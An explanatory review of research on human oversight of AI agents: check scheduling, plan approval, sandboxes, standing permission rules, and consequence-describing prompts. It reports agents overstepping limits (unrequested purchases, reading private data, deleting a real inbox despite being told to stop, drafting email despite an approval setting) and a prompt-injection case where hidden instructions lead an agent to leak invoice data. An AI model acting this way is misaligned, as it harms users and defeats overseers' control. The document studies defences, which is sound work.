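The model finds the schedule with the shortest expected time by working backwards from the end of the task. For each step the user might have verified, it calculates the expected remaining time for each possible next check and keeps the shortest. In one five-step example, the steps' chances of success are 70, 70, 90, 85 and 85 per cent, and all the time parameters are equal. Once the user has verified the first step, the best schedule is to check after steps two and three and then wait until step five.

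Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8, 12 and 16 steps. Each person did every type of task twice, once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. The researchers planted an error early, midway or late in the task, except in the shopping task, which had only early and late errors. Each person also did one task with no error, so that they would not always expect one.

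The model's checks cut the average task time by 13.5 per cent, from 265 seconds to 229. Most of the benefit came from catching early errors.

| When the error occurred | Change in total time with intermediate checks |
| --- | --- |
| Early | About 29% less |
| Midway | About 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

People spent more time on confirmation overall, but each check was 38 per cent shorter because it covered fewer steps. They also spent less time looking for errors and waiting for the agent to redo its work.

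Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred a single check at the end and two had no preference. Most (77 per cent) disagreed that the checks disrupted their work.

The experiment shows that a few well-placed checks can be better than one at the end, but it doesn't show that the model's schedule is the best one, because participants did not try checking at regular intervals or after every step. The comparison also favoured early checking, because every task contained an error. At the success rates the researchers gave the model, about a third of such tasks would have had none. Their view that agents often fail is based on language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, and a more reliable agent would need fewer checks.

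The agent's running time made up about 78 per cent of the total time, so much of the saving was in waiting rather than checking. The model also leaves out the effect of interrupting a user who is doing something else, which could matter a good deal in an office. It assumes that people who check will find the error, although participants in the first study missed an error in five of 40 trials.

The model counted only time, so a wrongly deleted file mattered only for the minutes needed to redo the step. Participants instead wanted more checks on important tasks and fewer on tasks they considered trivial, such as shopping. But agents often failed at the shopping task, so the model scheduled more checks there than people expected.

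## What a system should ask about

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* holds that people can't approve every action when AI agents carry out long chains of actions. It recommends that people decide at defined points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is.

This is consistent with asking only about risky changes, but a designer still has to choose what to show the person. The system can ask about a whole plan, work within fixed limits, follow rules the user wrote earlier, or describe the outcome of a change instead of the command. Each method removes some checking but creates other work.

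### Approving a whole plan

With plan approval, the agent writes a plan, and the user approves, changes or rejects it before the work starts. One decision can then cover 60 commands, which would take 35 minutes to judge individually at 35 seconds each. A user might read the plan in three minutes.

The timing is also better, because the user has just described the task and is still thinking about it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* recommends settling ambiguities at this stage for the same reason. It cites a study in which letting coding agents ask questions about vague tasks improved success by up to 74 per cent. However, success here means finishing the task, so the figure doesn't show whether the questions prevented harm.

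The new work is drafting and revising the plan. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, this work included rewording instructions over several rounds and giving the agent partial solutions to build on.

A plan also leaves the agent to choose the commands. "Remove the old test data" sounds sensible, but the agent might do it by deleting a folder that also holds the only copy of something else. The user would have approved the goal without seeing the deletion. Agents also change course as they discover new problems. Requiring them to ask again at every departure from the plan brings back many of the prompts, but otherwise they end up doing things the user didn't approve. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful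 proxy" for what it would do.

Claude Code users reject plans far more often than commands, which suggests that they read the plans. The rejection rate doesn't show whether they spot the dangerous ones. To measure that, researchers would need to plant a harmful step in a plan, as Anthropic's vendor did with commands.

### Boundaries within which the agent need not ask

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code that limits which files the agent can change and which servers it can reach. Inside those limits, the agent runs commands without asking. If it tries to go outside them, the user gets a prompt.

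A sandbox must limit both file access and network access. If only file access were limited, an agent that obeyed hidden instructions could send the user's secret keys to a stranger. If only network access were limited, the agent could alter system files and escape from the sandbox. The operating system enforces both limits, so they apply even to a script whose contents a permission prompt wouldn't have shown.

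Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent in internal use. At that rate, a programmer who would have seen 200 prompts sees 32, and checking them carefully at 35 seconds each takes about 19 minutes instead of nearly two hours. Anthropic gives no details of how it measured the reduction, and its employees may work differently from its customers. The figure also does not measure how carefully people answered the remaining prompts.

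With a sandbox, the user has to decide which folders and servers the agent may use, and then judge requests for exceptions. These may be harder to judge than the routine requests that the sandbox removed. A request to connect to an unfamiliar server gives the server's name, but the user has to work out why the agent needs the connection and what it will send. The sandbox also doesn't check whether the changes it permits are good ones, so an agent that is allowed to edit a project can still ruin it.

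Boundaries tend to widen over time. Users click "always allow" to get past a prompt and rarely go back to undo it, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security* found that only two of 21 products had any way to narrow the limits again. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work. After giving it access to a folder, they found no way to withdraw that access within the session, and old sessions still had the permission when reopened.

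Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) also argues that an administrator should set a limit that allows no exceptions when judging an exception takes expertise the typical user lacks. Most Claude Code users are developers who can read a shell command, but office workers can't reasonably be expected to. This argument seems right, since users who can't understand a prompt will give nominal approval at best. Cowork therefore runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folders the user has shared with it.

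Anthropic's usage data also show that experienced Claude Code users have, in effect, switched from consent to management by exception on their own. They approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. Anthropic warns that this requires users to notice when the agent goes off track, which gets harder as agents write more ambitious commands. A sandbox limits the damage when the user notices late.

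### Standing rules

A programmer might write standing rules that always let the agent run tests and never let it publish anything. The programmer then doesn't have to answer the same requests repeatedly, but someone has to write the rules, foresee the cases they will cover and revise them when they turn out wrong.

How well a rule protects users depends partly on how the system enforces it. Many products let users write instructions in ordinary language, which the agent's model has to follow. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Separate software that blocks forbidden actions works even when the model doesn't follow instructions, but it needs precise rules, which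 most people can't write. Having a language model write the rules only partly solves this problem. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* reports that one research system that did so, AgentSpec, missed nearly 30 per cent of the necessary constraints.

The software also has to recognise which actions a rule covers. Yan built a program that uses the description of each tool available to an agent to sort the tools by consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. In a simulation of "never" rules, the program failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4 per cent of those it should have allowed. When the program referred doubtful cases to the user, missed tools fell to 11 per cent but unnecessary interruptions rose to 7 per cent.

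### An experiment with standing rules

Yan then tested whether writing their own rules protects users better than answering each request. In August 2026, 113 American adults from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as adding $12 travel insurance, reading the user's bank transactions and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

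The first group approved or refused every action. For the second group, an AI model had already reviewed the actions. It allowed eight and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Participants in the third group first set four standing rules, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically. Every group saw the same plain-language descriptions of the actions.

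| | Asked about every action | AI model reviewed first | Own standing rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The group with standing rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, it blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that answered every request and 14.5 points less than the group with AI review. Only the 20.1-point difference remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Required actions went ahead at a high rate in all three groups, so the other two groups didn't block more overreach by refusing everything.

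Most of the rules left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for 10. The assistant attempted 245 overreaching actions in this group and carried out 148 of them. Participants had approved 133 of those when asked, and only 15 ran automatically under a rule. The weak protection therefore came mainly from participants' answers to prompts, not from overly permissive rules.

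Every attempt to read private information that day was overreach, so a firmer rule of "never" would have blocked them all without stopping a required action. But participants wrote their rules before they knew what the assistant would try, and 23 of the 35 chose to be asked. In the other three categories, "never" would have blocked useful actions as well as overreach.

The rules didn't clearly save time either. Participants who wrote rules spent about 13 seconds less in total than those who answered every request, but the plausible range ran from 46 seconds less to 21 seconds more. The saving should grow over weeks of use, because people write the rules only once.

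The recruitment was flawed because Yan assigned people to groups at random at first, then added more people to the standing-rules group alone. Among the 94 randomly assigned participants, the rules group did even worse, blocking 25 points less overreach than the group that answered everything, though the rules group had only 16 members.

### Whether fewer prompts bring more careful answers

These results fit poorly with the idea that people answer more carefully when asked less often. Participants with standing rules saw about 40 per cent fewer prompts than those who answered everything, yet they approved a much larger share of the overreaching requests they saw. The pattern held for all seven actions. When the assistant asked to read private messages, 17 of 23 people with rules approved, compared with 12 of the 34 who answered every request.

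Selection explains part of the gap but can't explain most of it. Anyone who had chosen "never" for private information didn't see that prompt, so the people most likely to refuse were missing from the count. But even if we count every action that a rule blocked as a refusal, 60 per cent of the overreach in this group went ahead, compared with 40 per cent in the group that answered every prompt.

The group with AI review saw only ten prompts, seven of which concerned overreach, and refused slightly less than the group with 18 prompts. It should have refused more if people became more careful when prompts were fewer and a larger share of them were bad.

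Neither comparison provides much evidence about fatigue, because the whole session took about 11 minutes and 18 prompts are few compared with the hundreds a coding agent can produce. Cutting 200 prompts to 30 might still make people more careful. But the experiment does show that designers shouldn't assume cutting prompts will, by itself, improve the answers to those that remain.

Yan could not determine why people with rules approved more. One guess is that they felt the rules were already protecting them, so a request that got through seemed safer. That would be a form of complacency.

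It is also unclear how many of these approvals were mistakes. Nothing was at stake in the simulation, and someone offered $12 travel insurance may want it. In all three groups, more than 80 per cent approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Participants' answers to questions before the day began are better evidence of a problem. In 56 cases, a participant had said that the assistant should never do something, then wrote an "ask" rule that covered it, and later got the prompt. They approved the action in 24 of those cases. Some may have changed their minds, but it is unlikely that all of them did.

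Participants reported feeling in control in all three groups, so a designer who relied on their ratings would have missed the difference in protection.

Yan suggests that software could offer narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one particular person after several approvals. That would settle more questions in advance, but it carries the danger that Salerno and colleagues described, because the software could turn careless approvals into a permanent rule. For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel. This is also management by exception, and it works only if the user is watching.

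### How acceptable steps add up to a bad result

A person can judge every request correctly and still get an outcome they would have refused. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". While working, the agent reads a supplier's note containing hidden instructions that lead it to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

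Together, the agent's steps would send the auditor exactly what the user wanted to withhold, but nothing in the request looks wrong. The user allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is the right recipient and the file has an ordinary name. Reading the invoices was acceptable, since the agent needed them, and so was creating a report. The evidence is in the file's history, which a prompt about the next step doesn't show.

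Hossain and colleagues distinguish this from a local violation, which is visible in the request itself, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient. Reading more carefully helps users catch a local violation. To catch the problem with the invoices, even a rested and attentive user would have to remember the original restriction, know how the agent made the file and connect the two.

### Requests that describe consequences

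The prompt that Hossain and colleagues designed shows the user how the action relates to the original restriction. It repeats the restriction word for word and shows the exact file and recipient. Just above the buttons, it states that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. The user can open the records behind this statement. The prompt leaves the user to decide whether the action violates the restriction.

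To produce the statement, separate software records what the agent does and ignores the agent's own account. When the agent creates a file, the software lists every source the file might contain. The list may include sources that aren't in the file, but this approach keeps sensitive sources from being left out. If the record is incomplete, the software reports the answer as unknown.

In the experiment, 80 volunteers were split evenly among four designs. The most important comparison was between the consequence prompt and a log that listed the same facts in chronological order. People who used the prompt approved somewhat fewer unsafe requests than those who used the log, though the difference could be due to chance. Most of the improvement over a short description came from giving people the facts, which probably mattered more than arranging them well.

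The arrangement seemed to make the facts easier to understand. People answered 82 per cent of comprehension questions correctly with the consequence prompt, 77 per cent with the log and 57 per cent with the short description. It did little to reduce effort. On a common workload questionnaire, the consequence prompt averaged 43.0 and the log 44.3, both well above the short description's 27.3. A designer can reasonably ask people to make that extra effort for a few requests, but not for hundreds.

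The consequence prompt gave no advantage in the hardest cases, where the violation depended on a chain of steps. Users of the consequence prompt approved seven of 30 such requests, and so did users of the log. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single sentence is too short to explain a long chain, and suggest a diagram or a step-by-step account. Either would presumably take even longer to read.

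Plain language alone doesn't seem to be enough. Yan's prompts also described consequences clearly, with wording such as "Read your private messages", and people still approved many of them. Those prompts didn't repeat the user's original request. Restating it next to the action might help people notice a mismatch, though nobody has tested this by itself.

The recording software can also block actions without asking a person. In a test with two small language models, Hossain and colleagues let it block any action that it classified as a violation or couldn't assess. The share of malicious runs in which the agent did something unsafe fell from 43 to 5 per cent for one model and from 48 to 6 per cent for the other. Each model also completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. When the researchers removed the comparison with the user's own restriction, so that the software relied on generic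 warnings about sensitive actions, it caught 30 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69, and false alarms tripled.

Hossain and colleagues suggest that software could block the clear violations and send people only the cases it can't decide. People would then depend on the software's summaries, and a confidently worded but wrong one could mislead someone who might have noticed the problem in a plain log. The experiment used only correct summaries, so it doesn't show how often people would catch a wrong one.

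### What is in products and what is only in research

Two reviews from 2026 compare the methods companies use with those researchers propose. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* covers 21 products and 59 research papers as of April.

| Method | Products that offer it (of 21) | Papers that study it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on files, networks or tools | 16 | 4 |
| Approval of individual actions | 15 | 5 |
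| Policies that users write in advance | 14 | 13 |
| Labels for which data the agent may trust | 0 | 8 |
| Automatic checks of each action against the user's request | 0 | 5 |

The zero in the last row is doubtful, because Anthropic had introduced auto mode in March, and its classifier compares the agent's actions with the user's messages. The review may use a narrower definition or rely on older documentation. The zero for trust labels is easier to believe, because such labels require users to think about where each piece of data came from, which few people do.

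Michael and Roesner compared 21 research proposals with five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, which they tried out in late May and early June. The products tended towards one of two extremes. Some constantly asked users for approval. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, for example, required approval for every action that a permission setting covered, and the researchers found no way to give it in advance. Others left the decision to software that users could barely see or control. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser.

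The two extremes could also appear in one product. The Claude chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", but it once created an email draft without asking while the setting was on. When the researchers asked why, it answered that it had inferred permission from their request. They found no way to prevent this except by blocking the tool or withdrawing its access. A user who relied on the setting would have believed they were seeing every request. These products change quickly, so these details may be out of date.

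Twelve of the research proposals tried to reduce the effort of setting permissions, twelve enforced permissions predictably without relying on an AI model's judgement, and eleven used formally defined rules, but none fully did all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, while most of the commercial agents allowed this.

Some of the effort-saving proposals predict what the user would approve. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites one that matched users' decisions 85 per cent of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because software that always answered "yes" would have matched 93 per cent of Claude Code users' answers in March.

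Products already use sandboxes, standing rules and plan approval, but the consequence prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested is a research prototype.

### Making people reason before they approve

Unlike those who want to spare users work, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that supervising an agent weakens the abilities needed to supervise it, because people who stop doing a task get worse at judging it. They also worry about a feedback loop in which tired users approve whatever sounds confident, and agents trained on those approvals may learn to sound confident.

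Their remedy includes what they call strategic friction, which makes the person think before approving. The person might write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't anchor their judgement. At important moments, the system might ask "What assumption does this approval rest on?" It might also offer several options instead of a single proposal to accept or reject.

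The obvious objection is that this brings back the work people wanted the agent to do. A pilot who must decide on a detour before seeing the computer's has to plan it by hand and then compare the two. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that too much oversight reduces the benefit of delegating to an agent and can also make the reviews worse. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge that people may dislike systems that make them think harder. They answer several other objections, such as that better tools will solve the problem, but not this one. Their position paper also has no experiment of its own, so it can't show that the benefits would justify the extra effort.

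Whether a reasoning question saves time depends on which changes the system asks it about. In the hypothetical day of 200 changes, one is harmful and would take 10 hours to repair. If the question takes a minute to answer, asking it about every change would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, and would save time overall only if it raised the catch rate by more than 33 percentage points. Asking it about only the 20 riskiest changes, which include the harmful one 80 per cent of the time, would take 20 minutes and need a rise of just over 4 points. Asking it about the other 180 could never save time, because the average expected repair time for each is only 40 seconds, less than the minute needed to answer.

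Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi would probably accept this, since they intend the questions for high-stakes moments and recommend letting the agent act alone within limits. The objection is therefore strong against adding friction to every prompt, but much weaker against adding it to a few. Even with only a few, people may learn to type the same answer each time, as they would with any repeated dialog.

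They also propose planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the reviewer catches them. A reviewer who misses one might take a break or move to another task. The planted errors would also show how often reviewers catch mistakes during real work, which few organisations measure. But they give reviewers more requests to check, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that employers could use the results to monitor and rate their staff. Reviewers who knew about the planted errors might also learn to recognise them and overlook real ones.
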